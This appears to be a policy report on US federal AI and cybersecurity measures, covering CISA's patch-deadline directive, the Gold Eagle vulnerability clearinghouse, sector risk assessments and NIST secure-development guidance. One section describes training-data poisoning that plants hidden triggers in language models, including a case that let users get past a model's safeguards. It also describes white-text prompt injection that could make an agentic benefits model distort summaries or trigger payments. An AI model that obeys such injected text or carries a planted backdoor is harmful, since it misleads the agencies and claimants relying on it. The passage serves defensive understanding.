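The resulting deadlines depend on which of the four criteria a flaw meets. A flaw that meets three or more is always due in three days, but one that meets only one may be due in 14 days, in 60 days or on no fixed date. News reports simplified this. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, for example, reported that the deadlines depended on how many criteria a flaw met. The table condenses the 16 possible combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University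 centre behind the decision method that CISA adapted.

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the catalogue and giving total control, if the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated |
| 3 days | Any other flaw that meets three of the four criteria |
| 14 days | All other flaws in the catalogue; unlisted flaws on exposed machines that either allow automated attack or give total control |
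| 60 days | Unlisted flaws that only meet the exposure criterion; unlisted flaws on unexposed machines that allow automated attack |
| Next major upgrade | Unlisted flaws on unexposed machines that attackers cannot automate, even if they give total control |

The deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on a government-wide security dashboard, whichever comes first. Sistany considers this the directive's most important detail, because almost every other reporting law he examined applies only after someone exploits a flaw. If agencies recorded their own findings by hand, they could avoid deadlines by looking for flaws less often. The dashboard makes that harder because it collects most of the data automatically.

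### Two flaws on an AI server

Suppose an agency runs a public chatbot on a server that also stores the chatbot's model weights. On Monday 11 January 2027, the agency's scanner records two flaws on that server.

Flaw A is in the software that receives users' questions. CISA added it to the catalogue that morning, attackers can automate the attack, and success gives them total control. The flaw meets all four criteria, so the agency must fix it by Thursday 14 January and check whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch generally does not remove an intruder.

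CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy summarises, divides the 72 hours after a listing into steps. Within two hours, staff decide whether the flaw calls for a full check. Within the first day, they copy the server's memory, which would be lost if the machine were switched off, and only then install the patch. On the second day, they look for signs of an intruder, such as unfamiliar accounts or large outgoing transfers. On this server, they should also check whether anyone copied the weights and whether the weights file still matches its stored fingerprint. By the end of the third day, they write a report.

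Flaw B is in a maintenance tool that only staff on the agency's internal network can use. Nobody is known to have exploited it, attackers cannot automate an attack, and it would give them only partial control. The agency must still fix it within 60 days, by 12 March, because exposure is judged for the machine rather than the flaw, and this machine faces the internet. If the tool ran on a separate machine that outsiders could not reach, the agency could wait for the next major upgrade, whenever that came.

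Taking the server off the internet would also move flaw B to the lowest tier, but it would not give the agency more time to fix flaw A, which would still meet the other three criteria.

The example also shows that deadlines depend heavily on whether attackers can automate an attack, and AI may be changing the answer. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, now requires providers to assume that attackers can do so unless there is evidence that they cannot (FedRAMP (2026)). Under that assumption, the deadline for fixing flaw B would be 14 days instead of 60.

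Sistany objects that the criteria give deep design flaws on internal systems the lowest priority, and that attackers can read the criteria too. CISA defends the criteria by saying that intruders inside a network mostly use stolen passwords and weak settings, which patches do not fix, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026). That pattern comes from attacks made when finding an obscure internal flaw took scarce expertise.

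### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

The 180-day period for agencies to comply ends on 7 December 2026. CISA does not appear to have published compliance figures yet. It will report progress annually to the homeland security secretary, the OMB director and the national cyber director, so systematic evidence may not exist before 2027.

CISA tested the scheme on one large agency's data before issuing the directive. About 1% of the agency's flaws would have needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could have waited for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026).

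Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can patch that quickly today. He also expects three-day deadlines to be frequent, which is compatible with CISA's 1%, since an agency with 200,000 open flaws would have 2,000 urgent ones. Bitsight's data support his doubts, as agencies missed the one-week deadline for almost half of the critical flaws it tracked.

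Sorting the flaws takes work too. CISA says it publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every flaw that has an official identifier, leaving agencies to judge only whether their machines are exposed. *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, by Garrity of VulnCheck, found that CISA's assessments covered only 45.8% of flaws. VulnCheck sells the missing assessments, so it benefits from pointing out the gap, but agencies can easily check the figure. If it is right, their staff must judge automation and impact themselves for more than half of all flaws.

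### Why companies copy deadlines that don't bind them

Private companies use the catalogue mainly because it saves them work. A hospital's security team cannot investigate tens of thousands of new flaws a year, but it can check a free list of the ones that attackers use. CISA encourages this, and Butera urged everyone outside the civilian agencies to treat the directives as best practice, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists. In Bitsight's figures, most organisations outside government fix listed flaws sooner than other flaws but still miss the deadlines.

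Cloud companies that sell to the government have less choice. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP moved these dates to 7 December 2026 and 7 March 2027. Providers that don't comply by the end of the grace period will lose their certification. This is the clearest case of the directive changing private companies' obligations, and the penalty is harsher than any that agencies faced under the 2021 directive.

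Other companies may worry about blame. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people might mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. A company sued after a break-in could then have to explain why it took three weeks to fix a flaw that the government fixes in three days.

### Do tight deadlines lead to faulty patches?

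A team that has three days to install a patch has little time to test it. On the chatbot server, an update to the software that runs the model could stop the model from loading or slow its answers. Writing the patch is often the easiest step. Sistany argues that most of the work is in finding out what else a change might break, adapting the patch to older versions and scheduling the installation, though he knows of no published breakdown of the work that would settle this. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse may speed up the distribution of patches, but each agency must still install them.

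Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the flaw. Suppose an untested patch has a one-in-20 chance of taking the chatbot offline for a day, and a break-in would do as much harm as 30 days offline. Patching immediately is the better choice if waiting would raise the chance of a break-in by more than one in 600. An exposed flaw that attackers are already exploiting easily exceeds that threshold, but an internal flaw that nobody has exploited may not. In that case, rushing the patch would add risk for little benefit.

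The directive partly addresses the objection by reserving the three-day deadline for flaws that meet most of the criteria and giving agencies longer to test other patches. FedRAMP also lets cloud providers miss the directive's deadlines for listed flaws if they have valid technical reasons. They can reduce the risk while they work on a full fix, for example by blocking access from the internet.

The objection is strongest for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* finds that patching early and often, the usual advice, is rarely feasible there, and recommends combining the catalogue with manufacturers' documented workarounds. A plant operator who copied CISA's three-day deadline without using those workarounds could shut down a working pump to install a patch that nobody had tested on it.

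## What do the orders change for operators of critical infrastructure?

The orders of 2023 and 2026 have added almost nothing to what private operators of critical infrastructure must do. Under Biden's order, agencies assessed the risks of AI in each sector and published advice. Under Trump's, they launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that is voluntary for operators. Both efforts rely heavily on CISA, which lost nearly 1,000 employees after January 2025 and has only begun to replace them. A law that protects companies when they share threat data is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

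### Who oversees the operators

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and gives each at least one lead agency. The Treasury leads on financial services, for example, and the Environmental Protection Agency on water. Nine departments and agencies share the role, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). CISA coordinates their work.

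Private companies run most of this infrastructure, and a lead agency can usually advise them but not give them orders. To do that it needs a statute, and Congress has passed such statutes for only some sectors. Banks are among the most closely supervised operators. Federal examiners check their cybersecurity and can require changes, while a small water utility has no comparable federal examiner. After a breach of a Treasury system, leaders of four financial regulators assured House lawmakers that they were being "vigilant", according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026).

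For most other operators, the government relies on persuasion. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes councils where officials and companies talk confidentially, sector centres that collect and pass on warnings, and free security services from CISA. Observers disagree about how well these partnerships work, and some of the partnerships have attracted little interest.

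Biden had started to move towards firmer rules. In April 2024 he signed National Security Memorandum 22, whose principles included minimum requirements for managing risk to infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later told GAO that work on the memorandum had stopped for a policy review under an order that Trump issued in March 2025.

### What the risk assessments left out

In January 2024 the lead agencies submitted the first of the yearly AI risk assessments that Biden's 2023 order required, one for each sector and one for election systems. GAO checked the 17 documents against six steps drawn from federal guidance and found that none completed all six.

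| Step | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| List the sector's uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Rate the level of each risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| List protective measures | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The most damaging gap was that only one assessment covered how likely its risks were, and an agency cannot sensibly rank risks without that information. Suppose a water utility faces two dangers. Its AI-controlled chemical dosing has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would cost $10 million. There is also a one in two chance each year that criminals will use AI to write an email that tricks a clerk into paying a false invoice for $100,000. The dosing failure would have the larger impact, but its expected loss is $10,000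 a year, compared with $50,000 for the email. On cost alone, the utility should start by training its clerks.

Some other gaps were more basic. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping a network reliable without describing any of them. GAO withheld the names of the agencies and sectors because the documents might contain sensitive information, so a hospital or power company can't tell whether its sector's assessment was among the weaker ones.

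The agencies blamed the gaps in their assessments on the order's 90-day deadline and a lack of data on how companies use AI. DHS also deserves some of the blame. Most agencies had followed its template, which left out likelihood, a rating of each risk, and links between risks and protective measures. All 17 assessments missed the same step, which is more likely to result from the template than from mistakes by individual agencies. DHS issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood.

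DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025. Trump revoked the 2023 order before that date. In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, and DHS had moved the completion date to 31 March 2027. A 2021 defence act still requires lead agencies to assess risks to their sectors, but without the yearly deadline for AI that Biden had added.

### The guidelines, the board and the framework

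In April 2024 DHS used the assessments to write safety and security guidelines for operators. According to PYMNTS's *US Issues Stark Warning on AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, the guidelines cover three kinds of danger: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. For a hospital, these might be a faked phone call in a doctor's voice, tampering with software that reads scans, and software that misreads scans without any tampering. Agencies had proposed measures such as checking data and models, having people monitor automated processes, and writing policies on AI use.

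Biden had allowed 240 days to start making the guidelines mandatory. That period expired around the end of 2024, weeks before he left office, and the guidelines remained voluntary.

Biden also told DHS to set up an AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory group of experts from companies, universities and government. DHS worked with the board on a framework, published in November 2024, that divides responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, operators, civil society and government. Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure* notes that the framework uses the same three categories of danger as the guidelines. Such a framework can help a hospital decide what to ask a supplier before buying an AI tool. CISA officials told GAO that the framework considered how much harm a failure could do but not how likely the failure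 was, the same gap GAO had found in the assessments.

The board lost its presidential mandate when Trump revoked the order, and DHS does not appear to have published any of the board's work since. The guidelines and the framework remained as advice. DHS had planned to update the guidelines as AI developed, but both documents predate Claude Mythos and similar models. An operator relying on them in late 2026 would underestimate how quickly attackers can work.

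### How a report passes through Gold Eagle

The 2026 order dealt with that problem more directly. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies, and the White House (2026) announced it, under the name Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. CISA and the Defense Department help the Treasury run it, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials also planned to use advanced models, including Mythos, to search for flaws themselves.

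A researcher who uses an AI model to find a flaw in a free software component used in many hospital record systems can report it through VINCE, a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute's CERT/CC team has long coordinated the handling of software flaws. The researcher can stay anonymous, or leave contact details and join the discussion with the software's makers, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.

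Gold Eagle's software then checks whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. If 40 people run the same model on the same code, the maker should receive one case instead of 40. A valid report opens a case for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the details normally become public once a fix exists. Analysts at CERT/CC work with the maker on the fix, and VINCE publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy.

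Published accounts differ on the order of these steps. In Mondaq's account, reports enter through VINCE and Gold Eagle then sorts them. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA described Gold Eagle in August as an additional reporting channel that screens reports and then opens cases in VINCE.

Gold Eagle is supposed to determine which flaws need immediate action, and this ranking is probably the most useful step for operators. It could spare security teams from a flood of patches, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on software flaws, said in October, "Most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored."

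Small operators do not have to monitor the Gold Eagle platform themselves. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, takes part in it and has promised to pass relevant findings to its members, who can also apply to join Gold Eagle directly (WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*).

The government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has handled or how many fixes resulted. The White House said at the launch that intake had begun. In the latest indication of volume, Gazlay said on 28 October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, but this is a planning figure and does not show how many operators are safer.

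### What Gold Eagle lacks

Gold Eagle started without new money, as the White House announced that it would use the government's "existing authorities and resources". In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without enough analysts, reports could wait weeks or months.

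Her concern holds even if AI does most of the sorting. If 200,000 reports arrive in a year and software eliminates 95% of them, 10,000 remain. At four hours each, they would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 analysts working full-time for a year.

The clearinghouse also can't order a company to fix a flaw, though it coordinates repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Reporting to it is voluntary. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, expects people to keep telling a program's makers first and to use Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination.

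Chainguard has its own coordination project, Athena, whose partners include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat have started another, and the Linux Foundation a third. Alex Stamos of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Stamos and Chainguard's Lorenc both work for companies in this market, so their doubts about a public competitor deserve somewhat less weight. Lorenc still thinks the government has an important role in telling people about flaws and how to respond. The government also knows more than any company about which systems foreign hackers are targeting.

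The choice of the Treasury has drawn more criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains the choice. Moussouris objects that people who find and fix flaws have trusted CERT/CC for decades, while the Treasury has no such relationships. She also warns that a central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target for hackers. VINCE is housed at a university rather than in the Treasury's own systems, but the recent breach at the department is unlikely to have reassured companies deciding whether to report.

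Rushed patches are a risk for operators as well as agencies. The Hindustan Times reported that patches for flaws found by AI led to outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies in November 2026. Nobody has publicly tied those patches to Gold Eagle, but a clearinghouse that distributes patches faster without helping operators test them could cause more such outages.

### The law that protects companies when they share

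Gold Eagle's data exchange relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The act lets companies share signs of an attack and defensive measures with each other and with the government, and protects them from liability when they do. It also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules, CNA reported.

Suppose a bank sees hundreds of login attempts from one internet address and finds a malicious file on an employee's laptop. Under the act, it can send the address and the file's fingerprint to other banks and the government within minutes. Without the act, it could still send them, but its lawyers would first want to consider whether the monitoring was lawful and whether a customer might sue over the disclosure. Meanwhile, the attacker might have moved on to another bank.

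Congress gave the act a ten-year term, ending on 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, the first time during the 2025 government shutdown (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress revived it until 30 September 2026, then extended it to 11 December in a stopgap funding bill.

Most stakeholders want a longer extension. On 1 November a coalition of 35 business associations, representing banks, hospitals, water utilities and others, asked Congress to extend the act to 2035 through the annual defence bill (MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The House has passed that provision, but a Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, also insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech,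 according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Another short extension is quite possible. Government funding runs out on the same day, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists a stopgap into January or March 2027 among the most likely outcomes. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called short renewals "counterproductive" (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). A company might hesitate to spend months building an automatic feed of threat data if its legal protection could end before the feed is running. But nobody appears to have measured how much sharing fell during the two lapses, so the warnings about another lapse remain predictions.

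Even with the act in force, some companies may not feel safe reporting flaws in their own systems. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that giving such information to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. If a bank reported an unfixed flaw in March and thieves used it in May, the report could be used as evidence against the bank. On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed ways to remove this fear, but the administration announced no decision in its statement.

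### More tasks for a smaller CISA

Since June 2026, CISA has issued a demanding directive on software flaws, helped run Gold Eagle and launched CI Fortify, a programme to help operators maintain essential services during major disruptions. It also advises the NSA director on which AI models need review. It has had to do this work with far fewer people than it had under Biden.

About 1,000 employees, nearly a third of the workforce, left CISA in the first months of Trump's second term. Trump's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the agency from 3,732 posts to 2,649, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA probably needed about 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year.

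The administration has since started to reverse course. On 25 November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected more than 400 others in the coming months, with the usual hiring limits waived (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*). If they all arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will still have roughly 400 to 600 fewer people than in January 2025, depending on whether the figure of 1,000 already includes the first 200 hires. But the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut $385 million and about 867 posts, which is more posts than the hiring drive would fill (MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*).

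CISA also has red teams that break into networks with the owner's permission and show the owner how they did it. There is no reliable public count of how many testers remain, so the loss of testers is harder to judge than the loss of staff overall.

It is unclear how much the staffing cuts at CISA have weakened the defence of infrastructure. Democrats in Congress asked GAO in August to find out (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Senator Mark Warner had already asked CISA whether it could still support states and local governments (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). At least some of the work continues. Senator Elissa Slotkin said CISA identified a threat to water systems in July 2026 and briefed states, including Michigan. She raised the example because the administration had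 proposed cutting the programmes behind such warnings.

Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, told senators that more money does not necessarily mean more security. That is true when the money buys badly chosen software, but much of what small operators need from CISA is staff who answer the phone or visit sites. LoSapio promised only to study the agency's needs if confirmed. CISA has had no confirmed director since Trump returned to office, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee 'disqualified' after nomination hearing*.

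### What a community bank can get

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Trump's 2026 order is meant to make security tools more accessible to small operators, including, where appropriate, the most capable AI models. One such operator might be a bank with 60 employees, two of whom look after its computers, that runs its accounts on an outside supplier's software.

A community bank is unlikely to get early access to a powerful new model, because the trusted partners seem to be existing customers of the large AI developers. No community bank or rural hospital has publicly reported receiving such a model under Trump's order. A bank can use CISA's free services and its list of exploited flaws, but it could already do that before the order.

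Gold Eagle is new, and it helps the bank mostly through its software supplier. If a researcher reports a flaw in the accounting software, CERT/CC contacts the supplier, which writes a patch and sends it to every bank that uses the program. The two employees may never hear of Gold Eagle, but they still have to decide whether to install the patch that night or test it first. After the November outages, they have good reason to test it.

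The bank's position could change if examiners start asking about the clearinghouse. Mondaq's *White House Launches "GOLD EAGLE" AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* advises financial institutions to expect that regulators may eventually want them to take part or at least consider the clearinghouse's findings. Using the voluntary service would then become a practical duty for banks, and the bank would need someone to read the warnings and record what it did about each one.

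A rural hospital faces less pressure from examiners but also gets less help. Its scanners and infusion pumps may run software that only the manufacturer can change, so Gold Eagle might warn it about a problem it cannot fix. The hospital could put the pumps on a separate network and watch for unusual data leaving the building. Gazlay recommended both kinds of measure in October because most attackers "are still just walking in by the tools they know how to use". A hospital can take these steps without waiting for a new model or a federal programme.

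## What do the orders change in how AI systems are built and secured?

Presidential orders have produced federal advice on building AI systems securely, but none has made developers follow it. The 2023 order required NIST to write the main guide, which outlasted the order. A separate rule required software suppliers to sign a form about secure development until OMB made the form optional in January 2026. The strictest requirement now comes from Congress, which told the Pentagon in December 2025 to write AI security terms into its contracts.

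### What AI adds to ordinary software security

Every AI system contains ordinary software, with flaws that a supplier can find and patch in the usual way. The model inside it is different because it learns its behaviour from data instead of following a programmer's instructions. If a supplier sells a federal benefits agency a language model that summarises people's claims, an attacker could attack the model in several ways that would not work on a payroll program.

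One way is to poison the training data by planting text where the supplier will collect it, so that the model learns to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safeguards. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many current models are far larger, but size does not seem to protect them. In a separate study of 24 models, the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones.

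Inspection is unlikely to catch so few documents. A supplier that checks 100,000 random documents from a collection of one billion has about a one-in-40 chance of seeing any of 250 poisoned ones. Poisoning is even harder to detect after training because, unlike an altered line of code that a security tool can flag, poisoned text leaves no obvious mark in the finished weights.

The model's weights are a target for thieves and saboteurs. Attackers can also hide instructions in its inputs. A claimant might add white text on a white page telling the model to describe the claim as fully documented. A payroll program keeps its commands separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives both as text and may follow instructions hidden in the data. If the agency also makes the model an agent, with tools to update case files and send letters, the hidden text could trigger a payment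 as well as distort a summary.

### NIST's guide for model developers

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* arranges good practice in four groups: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software, and respond to vulnerabilities. Version 1.1, from February 2022, covers software in general. Biden ordered a companion for AI models, which NIST published on the day of his deadline, 26 July 2024. The companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), goes through the framework task by task, notes where AI changes the work, and adds six new tasks.

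| New task | Group | NIST's suggested priority |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the systems used for development, including those that hold models, for suspicious activity | Prepare | High |
| Protect training and testing data from unauthorised access and changes | Protect | High |
| Protect model weights and configuration settings in the same way | Protect | High |
| Check data for poisoning and tampering before using it | Produce | High |
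| Track where data came from, and record which data has no known origin | Produce | Medium |
| Include examples of attacks in the training and testing data | Produce | Medium |

In the first group, the AI additions mostly extend existing rules to new people and places. Data scientists, like programmers, need security training. People and programs should have only the access they need to the training systems, and monitoring tools should look for passwords left in readable form.

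The advice on protecting weights is the most demanding. Developers should permit only indirect access, so that a researcher can send the model questions through an interface but cannot open or copy the weights. They should also consider barring all human access to them. NIST recommends keeping the weights apart from the training data. It also recommends storing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from both, because someone who could alter the scoring could change what the model learns. Depending on the risk, developers can add encryption, approval by more than one person, or machines with no network connection. Suppliers should give customers digital signatures, so that the benefits agency can check that its copy is the one the supplier released.

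When producing the software, NIST recommends that developers log and check a model's prompts and answers, and clean or drop suspicious ones. They should scan any model they acquire for malicious content and retest their own models whenever they retrain them. NIST also suggests checking that no model makes important security decisions without a person involved. It treats AI-written code the same as human-written code, on the assumption that developers should check both.

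Models differ most from other software in how developers respond to flaws. A supplier can often patch a web server within CISA's three-day deadline, but removing the effects of poisoned data may mean repeating a training run that lasted months. Booth and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide in advance when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version. Keeping the old training data also helps, because reviewing it may reveal the cause of the flaw.

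### Where the guide stops short

NIST's task on data origins asks developers to track the origin of data only "when known". A supplier that collected most of its text from the open web could follow this advice by recording most of its data as having no known origin. That record would show investigators where to look first after an attack, but it would not keep poisoned text out.

The companion also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, which is when agents use their tools. Its advice on checking prompts helps against hidden instructions but does not specify which case files an agent at the benefits agency should be able to change. October's voluntary practices on AI incidents cover agents that act without instruction, but only during training and testing.

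Banerjee and Aarne argue that no framework maps the ways an attacker could corrupt a model, defines levels of security against them or gives concrete defensive guidance. This is slightly overstated, because NIST's companion does cover poisoning and tampering, but they are right that it lacks detail. It tells developers to choose suitable methods for analysing data and lists several, such as filtering and anomaly detection, but doesn't specify how much checking is enough. NIST was considering adding examples of how to carry out each task.

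That generality lets one document serve both a company training its own model and a firm adapting someone else's. It may also have helped the companion survive Trump's revocation of Biden's order, which had supplied the companion's definition of the models it covers. NIST did not withdraw the document and is using it as a basis for newer guidance.

### The overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

The newer guidance would deal with some of these gaps, but NIST has not finished it. One project builds on SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, such as rules on who may log in and what a system must record. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays:

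- using and adapting generative AI, such as the benefits agency's model
- using and adapting predictive AI
- running a single AI agent
- running several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The developer overlay could matter most to suppliers, because NIST plans to match the catalogue's controls to the tasks in SP 800-218A. A federal security officer could then check how a supplier handles model weights using the same terms as in other security checks. But NIST has told organisations they may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

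NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. On 20 October 2026 the project page still had only those two documents. The benefits agency therefore has no draft overlay for its language model or for agents.

The other project is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets out three areas of work. At the benefits agency, these would mean protecting the model that summarises claims, using AI to sort alerts about suspicious logins, and preparing staff for fake emails written by AI. For each of the framework's detailed goals, the draft adds AI-specific considerations and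 a proposed priority.

NIST called this version an "initial preliminary draft", took comments on it until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. It planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, but in November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". By then, NIST had changed the titles of both projects to comply with Trump's September order on "super intelligence".

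A finished profile could matter even without legal force, because regulators, federal agencies and people suing over a breach might use it as a benchmark for reasonable security, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A preliminary draft gives them much less to rely on.

### The form that software suppliers had to sign

The government once had a way to make NIST's framework a condition of sale. In 2020, attackers broke into federal networks through tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds. Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which told NIST to identify practices for securing the software supply chain. In September 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a statement from each supplier that it followed certain practices in the framework before they used its software. The rule covered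 new software and major new versions of existing software.

The standard form for these statements took another 18 months. The White House approved it in March 2024, and CISA opened an online repository for completed forms later that month, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Suppliers attested for themselves, so the form's reliability depended on the company signing it.

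In January 2025, Biden tried to strengthen the scheme with Executive Order 14144, which called for "more rigorous" management of supplier risks, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The order would also have added the form to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. Trump's Executive Order 14306 narrowed Biden's order in June 2025, and the plan for the purchasing rules was dropped. Many companies took this as a sign that Trump disliked the form, according to Mondaq's *Software De-Simplified*.

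Trump kept the work on the framework going. Under his June order, NIST issued a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*). Five weeks later, OMB ended the requirement that had made suppliers pay attention to the framework. Its director, Vought (2026), cancelled M-22-18 and a companion memorandum in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. They may still use the form or ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, but neither is required.

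Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and objected, fairly, that it ignored insecure hardware. His other criticisms are hard to judge because his memorandum gives no figures for what the forms cost or whether suppliers' products became safer. The best argument for keeping the form was its uniformity, since Mondaq describes it as one of the few cybersecurity requirements that applied to contractors across all federal agencies. A supplier with 20 agency customers could sign one form but now may face 20 different sets of terms. Small suppliers would find that hardest and may well come to prefer the old form.

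Suppliers could truthfully sign the form without having protected a model's weights or training data, because the White House approved it four months before NIST added the tasks covering them. Ending the form therefore removed less protection for AI models than it seems, but the government lost an existing form to which it could have added those tasks. The 2026 memorandum refers agencies to the framework "and associated appendices" but does not name the AI companion.

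### The national security track

The rules are becoming stricter for suppliers to the military and intelligence agencies. NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed in June 2026, gave the Defense Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to write baseline AI security practices for all national security agencies. They also had to propose standard methods for testing AI systems, including ways to verify that a system meets requirements. White House officials review both before publication, so suppliers could not count on seeing either in October.

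The memorandum's definition of AI security covers the model as well as chips, data centre storage, cloud services, the systems that collect and label data, and finished applications. A supplier that guards its model weights well could therefore still fall short if a contractor labels its data on poorly protected laptops.

Under NSPM-11, agencies may also partner with willing companies to help vet their staff, improve the physical and digital security of their data centres, and fund research too large for companies alone. Technical support would resemble what the government gives its weapons suppliers. Help with vetting could be especially useful, since Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats to a model's integrity, and an ordinary employer cannot check an engineer's foreign contacts as an intelligence agency can. All of this work depends on available funds.

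Congress went further in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to write a security policy for all the AI it uses. The policy must cover data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It was due 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) says the department also had to report on threats and defences by 31 August.

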